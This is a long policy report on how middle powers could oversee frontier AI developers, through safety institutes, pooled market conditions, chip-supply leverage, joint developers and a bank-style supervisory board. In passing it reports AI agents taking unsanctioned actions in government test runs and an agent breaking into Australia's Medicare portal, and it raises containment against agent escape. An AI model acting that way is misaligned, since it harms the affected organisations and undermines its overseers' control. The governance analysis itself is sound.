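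If the institute thinks a model is too dangerous to release, it can tell the company and British ministers. It has no power to delay the release, and the company does not have to explain why it went ahead.

### What the tests found in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, which occurred in 10 of its 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. These results show that the problem was not confined to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own test environments. The tests measured what the agents could do, so the 8 percent figure is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

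The institute ran the tests, so it had the records and could count the incidents itself, whereas Australia had to wait for an email from OpenAI. But a government that runs the tests may be responsible for what an agent does to somebody else's computer. An institute needs good containment before it accepts a powerful model, and a company could reasonably refuse to supply the model otherwise.

The institute's account came out around the same time as the two companies' own disclosures about their agents, so it is hard to say how much it influenced the companies. By early June, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law already required it to report some. By October it had promised to tell affected organisations immediately and to monitor its models more closely during training. In September,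 both companies also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

### Institutes in other countries

Few governments get access to models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's evidence on nine developers' recent flagship models, the only government testers are British and American. Google's outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro were three private organisations, although Google DeepMind had been working with the British government's institute for about two years. Meta also used private testers for its Muse Spark model. A government institute may have tested some of these models without the company saying so, but other governments can't rely on undisclosed tests.

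| Institute | Main arrangement | Named as a pre-release tester of the nine developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes, for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 | Yes, for GPT-5.5 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Memorandum with Anthropic since October 2025, mainly on testing methods | No |
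| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Review of OpenAI's safety protocols after the Tumbler Ridge shooting | No |
| South Korea's and Singapore's institutes | Joint tests with other governments | No |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to evaluate models | No |

The American institute is part of the developers' home government, but its agreements with them are also voluntary. They give it access to major new models before and after release. It tested some models jointly with the British institute in late 2024, which let a middle power benefit from American access. Middle powers can ask for more joint tests, but the US government has to agree to each one.

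An international network has linked these institutes since November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its founding members include Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The members compare methods and run joint tests, the first of which used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that anyone could already download.

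Shared testing methods are useful even without early access. If Singapore and Canada test a model in the same way, they can tell whether it behaves differently in Malay and French, and a company can't dismiss one country's result by blaming an unusual test. But the network doesn't give other members the early access that Britain has. OpenAI's terms make pre-release findings confidential, so the British institute probably can't share them with South Korea without permission.

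Countries also make agreements in pairs. Australia and Britain signed one in May 2026 to share information about AI risks and good testing practice. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. Less than a month later, the OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. A new institute can quickly learn methods from an experienced one, but it still needs its own staff, secure computers and contacts at the companies.

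### How an institute can lose access

Schwab and colleagues find that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, because its tests can lead to binding orders and fines. Elsewhere, an institute needs the company's permission to run an evaluation and depends on the company to fix any problems the evaluation finds.

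A company can also withdraw that permission, or grant it for one model and not the next. An institute that publishes a damaging report may wonder whether it will receive the next model in time, and become more cautious even without a threat from the company. Governments therefore have good reason to agree the terms of access in advance, including how long the tests last and what the institute may publish, so that staff don't have to renegotiate them before every release.

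The developer's home state can also cut off access. As written, the American order of June 2026 would have covered British civil servants, and it isn't clear whether the British institute obtained separate permission to keep testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The institute could in principle keep testing Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. But governments most need independent tests of the models that Washington finds worrying enough to restrict. A British assessment of whether Fable 5's safeguards had a serious weakness would have been useful to both sides of the dispute.

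Chinese developers have given outside institutes very little access. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before releasing its model GLM-5, and the institute found no public mention of such tests by DeepSeek or Alibaba. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, any institute can download and examine them without asking. That gives testers deeper access than OpenAI normally allows, and the American institute used it to evaluate DeepSeek's models in 2025, though too late to influence their release.

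### How an institute can influence a company without legal power

Defenders of this arrangement argue that an institute doesn't need legal power to be useful. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards a week before release, the company has its own reasons to fix the problem. Governments also know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company can't easily learn elsewhere. A company is more likely to show its weaknesses to a government body that wants to help correct them than to one preparing to fine it.

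Publication can add pressure from customers and regulators. Hodes (2026), whom Schwab and colleagues cite, expects voluntary commitments to develop into common tests and standards, and then into market expectations that work much like regulation. A hospital or bank could refuse to buy a model that no independent body had tested. California has already gone beyond market expectations by making the Seoul frameworks a legal duty within two years.

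The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said that regulation would have to accompany them. The record since then supports him. Cooperation has worked best with companies that already wanted outside testing, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and has achieved little with DeepSeek or xAI, which both received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute. Quiet cooperation is also harder when fixing a problem that testers found would delay a profitable release, because the company then has a reason to dispute the finding. The public may not hear about the problem until the model is on sale.

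A middle power can use what its testers learn under voluntary agreements to write better law. After a few years of working with developers, officials know which tests are practical and how long they take. They can then require those tests of every company that sells in the country, including those that never volunteered.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

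Evaluators who work inside a company could fill the largest gap in the existing agreements. An institute that receives a model for three weeks sees it only briefly, usually near the end of its development. An evaluator inside the company could follow a model from training into internal use, read the records of its agents and ask why nobody had noticed a break-in. This would give a host state its first regular outside view of the stages that its own inspectors can't reach.

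The pledges cover third-party evaluators in general, so a company could meet them by using a private American organisation such as METR, without involving any foreign institute. If the evaluators report only to the company's board, a government such as Australia's will not learn what they found unless the company chooses to share it.

Illinois has written firmer terms into law. From 2028, SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days, so foreign governments can read them. But an annual audit covers what a company has already done, whereas an evaluator working inside the company might notice a problem in time to prevent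 harm.

While both companies are still working out the details, middle powers could ask them for two additions: a place for a tester from the international network, and permission for every evaluator to warn a foreign government directly when an agent has affected systems in its country. The second may be more useful, because another order like the one in June could exclude a British or Korean tester while an American evaluator kept working. Washington might restrict what that evaluator could send abroad, but it would have much less reason to stop a warning that an agent had broken into an ally's health system.

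## Pooling markets, supplies and development

A developer can leave Canada or South Korea without losing much revenue, but it would lose far more by leaving thirty countries at once. Washington would also find it harder to punish thirty governments than one. So middle powers could set the same condition for selling AI in all their markets. Those that supply the chip industry could decide together who receives their machines and parts. A group of countries could also fund a frontier developer of its own and become its home states.

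All of this depends on governments that can often do better for themselves by letting others bear the cost.

### A shared condition for entering the market

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argued for pooling markets in an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets depend on agreed safety requirements. Developers would have to let others test their models before release and accept independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and run a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a joint agenda, with clear red lines for developers, to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

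At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would welcome slower progress, but that it would take an agreement with their competitors, according to Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). A test that every developer must pass to sell in twenty large markets might ease this problem, because it would delay them all by about the same amount. It would not slow a Chinese company that sells only in China.

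There is some political support, but it is limited. Norway and Finland led the September appeal by 20 countries and the EU for controls on frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it. Britain did not, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised the UN that his country would lead work on a global agreement. The appeal does not commit any signatory to closing its market. Of the places LaForge and Orr name, only the EU already has binding testing requirements backed by large fines, so the others would have to legislate first.

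Middle powers have occasionally made Washington back down by acting together. When President Trump threatened tariffs on anyone who opposed his plans for Greenland, European governments stood by Denmark and prepared trade measures of their own, and he settled for a security pact. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* attributes this partly to alarm in financial markets. The same article finds more cases of weakness than defiance in the nine months after Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. It also notes that Brazil, India and South Africa are not sure Canada has the standing to lead them.

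### How ports enforce rules on foreign ships

Shipping has had a working version of pooled market access for more than forty years. Every merchant ship is registered in a country, called its flag state, which is supposed to check that the ship is safe. But owners can choose where to register, and some countries have competed for their fees by checking very little. If one port refused unsafe ships on its own, they would take their cargo to a neighboring port.

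In 1982, four years after the tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled its oil off Brittany, the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum on port state control. Each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. The memorandum is not a treaty, but the EU made inspections a legal duty for its members in 1995. More than two dozen authorities now take part, including Canada's, and other regions have copied the arrangement.

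An inspector boards the ship, reads its certificates and looks around. If something seems wrong, the inspector examines the ship more closely and can detain it until the owner repairs any serious fault. The result goes into a database that all the authorities use, so a ship that passes in Rotterdam can usually sail on to Antwerp without another inspection, while one with a bad record can expect more frequent inspections. The authorities also rank flag states by how often their ships are detained, and ban ships that repeatedly fail. In recent years they have carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detained the ship in about 4 percent of them.

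Ports treat a ship no better if its flag state has not ratified the safety conventions, so a government can't protect its shipowners by staying out of a treaty. This is why the precedent appeals to people who worry about American and Chinese AI developers.

The evidence suggests that inspections work, within limits. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied Swedish inspections and found that inspectors reported about 63 percent fewer faults at a ship's next inspection, though part of that drop may only reflect owners fixing what was on the list. Knapp and Franses (2007) estimated that each inspection lowers a ship's chance of a very serious accident by around 5 percent, which is a modest gain, but ships are inspected many times. Neither study shows how many bad ships moved to regions with laxer ports.

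### Where the comparison with ships fails

A ship has to dock, and port authorities can then detain it while its owner loses money every day. When a hospital in Seoul uses an American model, the model stays on the company's servers, so South Korea has nothing to detain. An open-weight model can be downloaded into the country, but a bad mark in a shared database doesn't affect a copy that has already been downloaded.

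Inspectors also see more of a ship than an outside tester sees of a model. They can lower a lifeboat without the owner's help, whereas outside testers usually depend on the developer for access to the model.

The biggest difference is that ports mostly enforce conventions that the main flag states helped to write and have ratified. There is no such convention for frontier AI, so a pool of middle powers would be applying its own standards to American companies, and the US government would object much more than Panama does when Rotterdam detains a Panamanian ship.

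Some of the method still applies. One member's safety institute could test a model before release and the others could accept the result, as ports do. A company with a poor record of reporting incidents could face longer tests in every member country. The members could also forbid businesses they regulate, such as cloud providers, banks and hospitals, to buy a model that has no result in the shared database.

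### Who would leave the pool first

If a developer sells the same tested model everywhere, countries outside the pool benefit from the testing without risking American tariffs. Each member would therefore be better off leaving, provided the others stay. If several leave, the developer may stop complying.

The first country to leave the coalition would gain the most, because it could offer companies an immediate launch while the others waited for test results, and it might get a trade concession for leaving. Governments that are in tariff talks with Washington or want American data centres would be under the most pressure. The United Arab Emirates signed the September appeal but is the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Canada wants to lead a coalition but dropped its digital tax within two days when trade talks were at stake.

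A pool could make leaving less attractive. Its members could agree that the condition takes effect only once markets of a certain total size have joined, so that no member faces US retaliation nearly alone. They could promise a joint response to tariffs on any member. They could also share detailed test results and incident warnings only with each other, so that a government would lose access by leaving. On the earlier cost calculation, retaliation makes enforcement not worthwhile for a single state, but in a pool it would fall on a group that shares the benefits.

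### Who could withhold what from the chip industry

Middle powers can bargain with supplies as well as access to their customers. The chips that train frontier models depend on inputs from a few suppliers in Europe and Asia. Experts call these inputs supply-chain chokepoints because few companies make them and buyers can't easily replace them.

| Place | What its companies supply | How soon a stoppage would probably hurt | What limits its use |
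|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon; it is the only maker of the most advanced type | A year or more for new machines, much sooner for parts and repairs | ASML needs American components and licences |
| Japan | Chemicals, silicon wafers and other chip-making equipment | Weeks or months, once factories use up their stocks | Buyers look for other suppliers; Japan relies on the United States for defence |
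| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors | Months | An American rival, Micron, makes it too; American troops help defend the country |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of nearly all leading AI processors, by TSMC | Months | Taiwan needs American support against China |

These stoppages would slow the construction of new data centres, and so the development of the next generation of models. They would not affect a model already running on chips the company owns, so a government could not use them to stop an agent that had broken into its health system.

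Withholding supplies also pushes customers to find replacements. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers (Bennett School, 2026). Lithography machines would take far longer to replace, because they have hundreds of thousands of components and building them requires skills that engineers learn on the job. Canon has spent years on an alternative without catching up.

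### What ASML gained for the Netherlands

If any middle power has a strong position, the Netherlands does. *Challenges to Chokepoints* examines how strong that position was, using Dylan's interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024. Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China some of its older but still advanced machines.

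At first sight the Dutch did quite well. The United States restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, partly to show that it would share the cost. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023. The Dutch controls followed in June, with licences that let ASML keep shipping for months. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 to 29 percent that year.

The former American officials, however, said the timetable had been part of the deal. The Dutch revoked some of the licences in January 2024 after Washington complained about the volume of shipments. In October 2023 the United States had also claimed authority over less advanced ASML machines, and the Dutch changed their own rules to match the following year. Washington could have moved faster by using its foreign direct product rule, under which it controls foreign goods made with American technology or software.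 Officials held back mainly because President Biden valued alliances, and none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

ASML's dependence on the United States explains much of this. ASML makes its most advanced machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, using a light source from San Diego. If the Netherlands cut off American customers, the United States could cut off ASML, and the damage would spread to ASML's suppliers, which are mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country real leverage only if the other side can't easily replace the product, would suffer more than the country would, and couldn't win by escalating, for instance through finance or defence.

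The case has limits as evidence. The Dutch were resisting an American request and never threatened to withhold machines from anyone, so it is unknown how Washington would have reacted to such a threat. The interviews also concern an administration that was unusually careful with allies, and its successor would probably be quicker to use the American rule.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment are more hopeful about chokepoints. They sort possible futures by how fast AI improves and how large the frontier premium becomes, and conclude that a strong place in the supply chain is valuable in almost all of them. They think it matters most where progress is fast and the premium is large, because the United States would then have the means and a motive to keep the best models for itself. The Dutch experience is compatible with this, since a country that can't force the United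 States to do anything may still be useful enough that the United States hesitates to cut it off.

### Leverage for access and leverage for norms

Winter-Levy and his co-authors are mostly concerned with how middle powers can keep access to models. Leicht also wants these countries to use their bottlenecks aggressively and negotiate jointly, but for the same purpose. Using a bottleneck to impose a safety test is much harder.

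Access is easier for a country to negotiate than testing, because the developer already wants to sell it and the country has to overcome only Washington's reluctance. Testing requires the developer to spend money and perhaps delay a release, so the company will ask its government for help. A broken promise of access is also obvious, because a hospital's software, for example, stops working. Governments could argue for months about whether a test was thorough, and few would halt chip exports in the meantime.

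A stoppage is also hard to target. If South Korea held back memory, developers that had passed every test would run short along with those that had refused testing. South Korea could instead try to require that its memory go only into data centres whose users accept outside audits. But SK Hynix's memory goes into a processor designed by another company, which may then pass through a server maker and a cloud provider before OpenAI rents it. Every company in that chain would have to pass the condition on. The United States can enforce such conditions because so many companies need its technology. South Korea would need the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to demand the same thing.

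Each of them would be tempted to defect. If Taiwan stopped making American processors, Samsung would gladly take some of the orders, so South Korea would gain by staying out. If the Dutch withheld their older machines, customers could turn to Nikon in Japan. If South Korea withheld memory, Micron, an American company outside any such pact, would be the first to benefit. The Dutch have no rival in the most advanced lithography machines, but for that reason they would take most of the American anger.

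### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

Many of these suppliers have already joined Pax Silica, a group led by the United States. Washington launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of AI models, chips and critical minerals among friendly countries. ITIF (2026) lists Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as the other founding members. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and by November the group had 26 signatories.

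The group is meant to reduce what the State Department calls "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position as a threat (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Officials had in mind China, which refines about 70 percent of many strategic minerals. But a middle power that withheld lithography machines to get safety tests would be using the kind of coercion the group is meant to prevent.

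On 15 November ten members, including Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, signed another declaration in San Francisco. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure together and proposed five working groups. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), places no duty on AI developers. But one working group will deal with security and resilience, and members could use it to ask for warnings when an American company's agent breaks into their systems. Washington would find this easier to accept than a test, because the same warnings would protect the supply chains it cares about.

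Pax Silica is not binding, which helps explain why Washington drafted a letter against joining China's framework as well. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that Washington wrote the draft for the 35 countries that signed a related American statement on AI, and tells them in it that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". According to Business Standard, the State Department has since told reporters that trusted partners can't also take a substantial part in initiatives with "a competing vision" for the technology.

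Kazakhstan, which prompted the warning, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The organisation had 38 members by August, and *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its growth. Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need, so Washington can't easily expel it. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, says it is considering the Chinese organisation too. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls the supply-chain work overdue but doubts that governments will want to rely on Trump's policies when the next president may drop them.

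The draft letter does not name China, so Washington could use the same argument against a group of middle powers that required American companies to pass its tests. Japan or South Korea would have to consider that before joining such a group.

### Building a frontier developer together

If several middle powers built a frontier AI developer together, they would have a home state's powers over it, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could order it to switch off its models.

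*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, makes the case for doing so. It counts 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The EU has committed over €20 billion to AI computing. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and plans call for five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027.

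Countries can save money by training a model together, because a developer pays for training once, however many people later use the model. Each country can then pay to run the model as much as it needs. Training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars when the article appeared, and projections pointed to several billion within a few years. Ten countries could afford that together, and each could run the finished model on its own machines and keep its hospitals' data within its borders.

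The talent figure makes the idea look stronger than it is, because it counts people like a French researcher who has worked in California for ten years. Such people might come back for a public project with enough chips, but someone would have to match their pay. European governments have pooled resources before, to build the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, but neither had to overtake rivals that replace their best product every few months.

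ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU pool development costs with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. It says that catching up by the usual methods may be too expensive for any one of them, and suggests investing in different ones, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world. Brookings also sees the best opportunity in robots and factories, where these countries already have the machines and data.

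### The case that the gap is too large

Leicht thinks middle powers are very unlikely to build frontier AI. They are behind in capital, energy, chips and talent, and competing today depends on data centres that others decided to build years ago. He points out that the most ambitious plans elsewhere would only match what the United States had a year earlier, while American companies were opening sites that use a gigawatt of power or more. One such site can hold several hundred thousand chips, so all five European gigafactories together might only equal a single American site. A more efficient method would not necessarily help, because finding it also takes computing power, and the leading companies have introduced new methods themselves.

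A serious attempt to catch up would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, and about $100 billion more for every six months of delay. The EU's €20 billion is about a twentieth of that $500 billion. Reed's figure is also far above the estimated cost of training one model, presumably because a developer has to build data centres, pay researchers and train several generations of models before it catches up. If both estimates are roughly right, middle powers can afford to train a good model together but would struggle to stay at the frontier.

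Leicht also worries that a project can fail slowly. Ministers who have spent hundreds of millions on a national champion will keep hearing that it is going well, and may push hospitals and offices to use its weaker models. That risk is real, but some developers are further behind than others. Business Standard reports that a new model from Mistral in Paris outperformed some advanced Chinese models in the autumn of 2026. A shared model that is a year behind could still serve as the fallback Leicht recommends.

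Chips would be harder to secure than money. A joint developer would have to buy most of them from Nvidia, and the United States could refuse the licences. The members might then have to bargain for chips with the leverage their own chokepoints give them, which they had hoped to use for access or safety. If the developer succeeded, the members would own one more company in a race that many of them say is too fast, and they would be tempted to hold it to weaker norms.

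A joint developer would also need a country to host its laboratory and main data centre. That country would in practice become the developer's home state, and the other members would depend on its goodwill as they now depend on Washington's. They could limit this dependence with a treaty that guarantees them access to the model's weights and gives each member's inspectors the right to enter the facilities.

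The easiest way for a country to benefit from a joint developer without contributing its share is to wait. If the project releases its model openly, a country that paid nothing can download it. Even if members keep the weights to themselves, each country would rather join in the fourth year, once it is clear that the model works. France and Canada have a further reason to hold back, since their best engineers and most loyal public customers already support Mistral and Cohere. But a member would gain the most in the short term by leaving to accept an American offer of guaranteed access. The Emirates used their money and energy to get such terms, according to Chatham House, and a developer might offer them to Britain or Japan as well if it feared a new competitor. To prevent this, members would have to pay most of their contribution at the start and forfeit it if they left.

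## A joint oversight board of states

A board of regulators would cost far less than a joint AI developer, and governments could join it without promising to close their markets. Canada has proposed one based on how countries supervise international banks. Bank regulators faced a similar problem fifty years ago. A bank's home state could inspect its head office, but people in other countries lost money when it failed.

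### Canada's proposal

In mid-September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told Bloomberg that "ultimately, a technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board would make sense, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The Financial Stability Board brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, according to one of its press releases (2026). Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

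Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that the new board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He had discussed the idea with G7 ministers that day.

An AI board that tested models itself would have a bigger job than the Financial Stability Board, which leaves bank inspections to national supervisors. It would need its own experts, secure computers and early access to models, which only the developers can give. The board could instead set testing standards and let national safety institutes run the tests. Solomon's remarks fit either design.

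Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised in September to work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. That work is close to what Solomon described, but she did not endorse a board. In November The Future Society and other campaign groups asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal, according to Uuk.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, Carney also urged governments to coordinate their oversight of AI. He met Xi Jinping there, but the Canadian account of their meeting includes no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

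On 3 December Solomon said Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly". Days earlier, the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. But when reporters asked whether the board would definitely go ahead, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, Global News (2026) reported.

### The September statement and the EU's push for a pact

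Other governments want an international body too, though they haven't agreed on what kind. On 21 September, the day before Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
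- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, although only governments can make testing mandatory. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found no such requirement outside the EU. The leaders' statement also creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Governments would have to negotiate those later.

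Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, says he messaged Carney about the statement and Carney agreed to join within ten minutes, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign when it came out, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. South Korea is not listed as a signatory either, so the Netherlands was the only main supplier to the chip industry that had joined.

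Some of the hesitation may be commercial. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said in September that calls to slow AI development help the American companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere in Toronto, similarly objects to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar". The statement contains no call for a slowdown, but tests that only OpenAI or Google could afford would still hurt Mistral and Cohere. A board could avoid this by reserving the expensive tests for the most capable models.

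The signatories left the form of the institution open. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under agreements with governments. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, he told Politico that it would ideally belong to the UN, but that he didn't want anyone to reject it for that reason alone.

The UN would also be slow. The president of its General Assembly has called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. Canada's board could start with a few governments and would not need a treaty.

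The EU is also seeking a global pact. The Financial Times reported in November that Brussels hoped for more success after voters' concerns about AI and data centres helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress. According to Uuk's summary of the report, von der Leyen sees an opening to discuss global rules with Congress but expects it to take time, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

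The election probably helps less than EU officials hope. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds majority. He also controls the agencies whose officials would represent the United States on a board. Without his agreement, the new Congress can do little more than pay for testing and try to make American agencies share the results.

### How bank supervisors divided the work

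On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had paid it Deutschmarks that day and were waiting for dollars in return. It was still morning in New York, and the bank there that handled Herstatt's dollar payments stopped sending them. Germany had supervised Herstatt, but banks in other countries bore part of the loss.

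The central bank governors of the main industrial countries responded by setting up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. In 1975 it agreed a short set of principles, the Basel Concordat, mainly to ensure that no foreign bank office escaped supervision. The host state would mainly check liquidity, meaning whether the local office could pay what it owed each day. The home state would check the solvency of foreign branches, meaning whether the bank as a whole owned more than it owed. The host state had the main responsibility for the solvency of subsidiaries, because they are separate companies under local law.

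In 1982 Banco Ambrosiano of Milan collapsed, and its holding company in Luxembourg defaulted. Italy refused to cover the holding company's debts, and Luxembourg had not supervised it because it was not legally a bank. The next year the committee revised the Concordat so that home states had to supervise a banking group as a whole, using its worldwide accounts. If a host state thought the home state was doing this badly, it could set conditions on the bank's local business or prohibit it.

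The Bank of Credit and Commerce International showed that this was not enough. It had a holding company in Luxembourg, main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, much of its management in London, and offices in about 70 countries, and no supervisor was responsible for all of it. Regulators from several countries began meeting in the late 1980s to share information, but they did not close the bank until July 1991, after years of fraud.

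In 1992 the committee turned its main principles into four minimum standards:

- A capable home authority supervises the whole banking group.
- The home and host authorities both consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
- The home authority can obtain information from the bank's foreign offices.
- A host that finds any of these standards unmet can restrict the bank or refuse to let it open.

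The standards were not law, so their force depended on how each country applied them. The United States had already passed a law in December 1991 that generally barred the Federal Reserve from approving a foreign bank's new branch unless a home authority supervised the whole bank. Banks that wanted to open branches in the United States therefore had a reason to ask their own governments for better supervision. In 1996 Congress relaxed the rule for banks whose home supervisors were still working towards whole-bank supervision.

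Home and host supervisors also meet in supervisory colleges, each covering a single bank. The home supervisor usually chairs the college. Members share what their inspections have found, plan joint work and prepare for a crisis. Outside the EU, a college generally can't overrule the home supervisor, and members depend on one another to volunteer bad news.

G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its standards aren't legally binding, but members promise to follow them and to accept peer reviews. In these reviews, experts from other countries check whether a member has kept its promises and publish their findings. The board can also embarrass governments that won't cooperate by naming them publicly, as it did with Libya and Venezuela in 2011.

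Large members are harder to shame into compliance. In 2014 reviewers for the Basel Committee found the EU "materially non-compliant" with the committee's rules on bank capital, but the EU kept the main exemptions that the reviewers had criticised.

### One model under banking rules

Suppose a technology stability board adapted these rules to the American model that the hospital in Seoul wants to use. The United States would be the home supervisor, probably through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and other countries where many people use the model would join the developer's supervisory college.

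The home authority would check the most dangerous capabilities before release. Other members could run tests that suit their skills. South Korea's institute, for example, might test whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Korean. Everyone in the college would receive the results, so the developer would not have to repeat each test in every country.

| Stage | If the home state supervises | If it does not |
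|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The home authority checks that agents can't escape their test environment, and tells the college about serious weaknesses | Hosts can ask the company questions but can't inspect it |
| Release | The home authority checks the tests, and hosts accept the results | Host institutes test the model, and hosts may delay it until they have results |
| Incident | The company tells the home authority, which warns the affected countries by a fixed deadline | Hosts make direct warnings a condition of selling the model |
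| A fault that the company won't fix | The home authority orders a fix for all users | Hosts restrict the model, for instance by barring hospitals and banks from using it |

If OpenAI and the home authority had met a three-day deadline, Australia would have heard about the Medicare break-in at least 26 days sooner.

The most useful part for host states would be an agreed right to restrict a model when its home state doesn't supervise the developer. South Korea could use the right without inventing its own grounds, and the same grounds would apply to French and American models. Washington might still retaliate, but it would have a weaker case that South Korea was singling out American companies.

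The board would first have to decide what counts as adequate supervision. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with its risks, but AI testers have no comparable measure. Neither home state would pass a strict test today, since American vetting is voluntary and China's assessments mostly concern political content. Every host could then restrict almost every leading model, but few would dare. The board could start with a gentler test, modeled on the American exception for banks whose home supervisors are still improving. Hosts could first demand test results and incident warnings, and refuse a model only if the home state made no progress.

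### With Washington and Beijing outside

When the Basel Committee began, American banks had branches in London and Frankfurt, and British and German banks had branches in New York. Each government was a home state for some banks and a host for others, so each wanted information that the others had. With AI, middle powers use American models but Americans use few of theirs, so the United States gives up a lot by sharing test results and gets little information in return.

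Hosts could also seize a bank's local assets. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in October 2008, about 300,000 British savers had money in its online accounts. Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the bank's assets in the country. South Korea could freeze an AI developer's bank account in Seoul, but that would not give it control of a model running in California.

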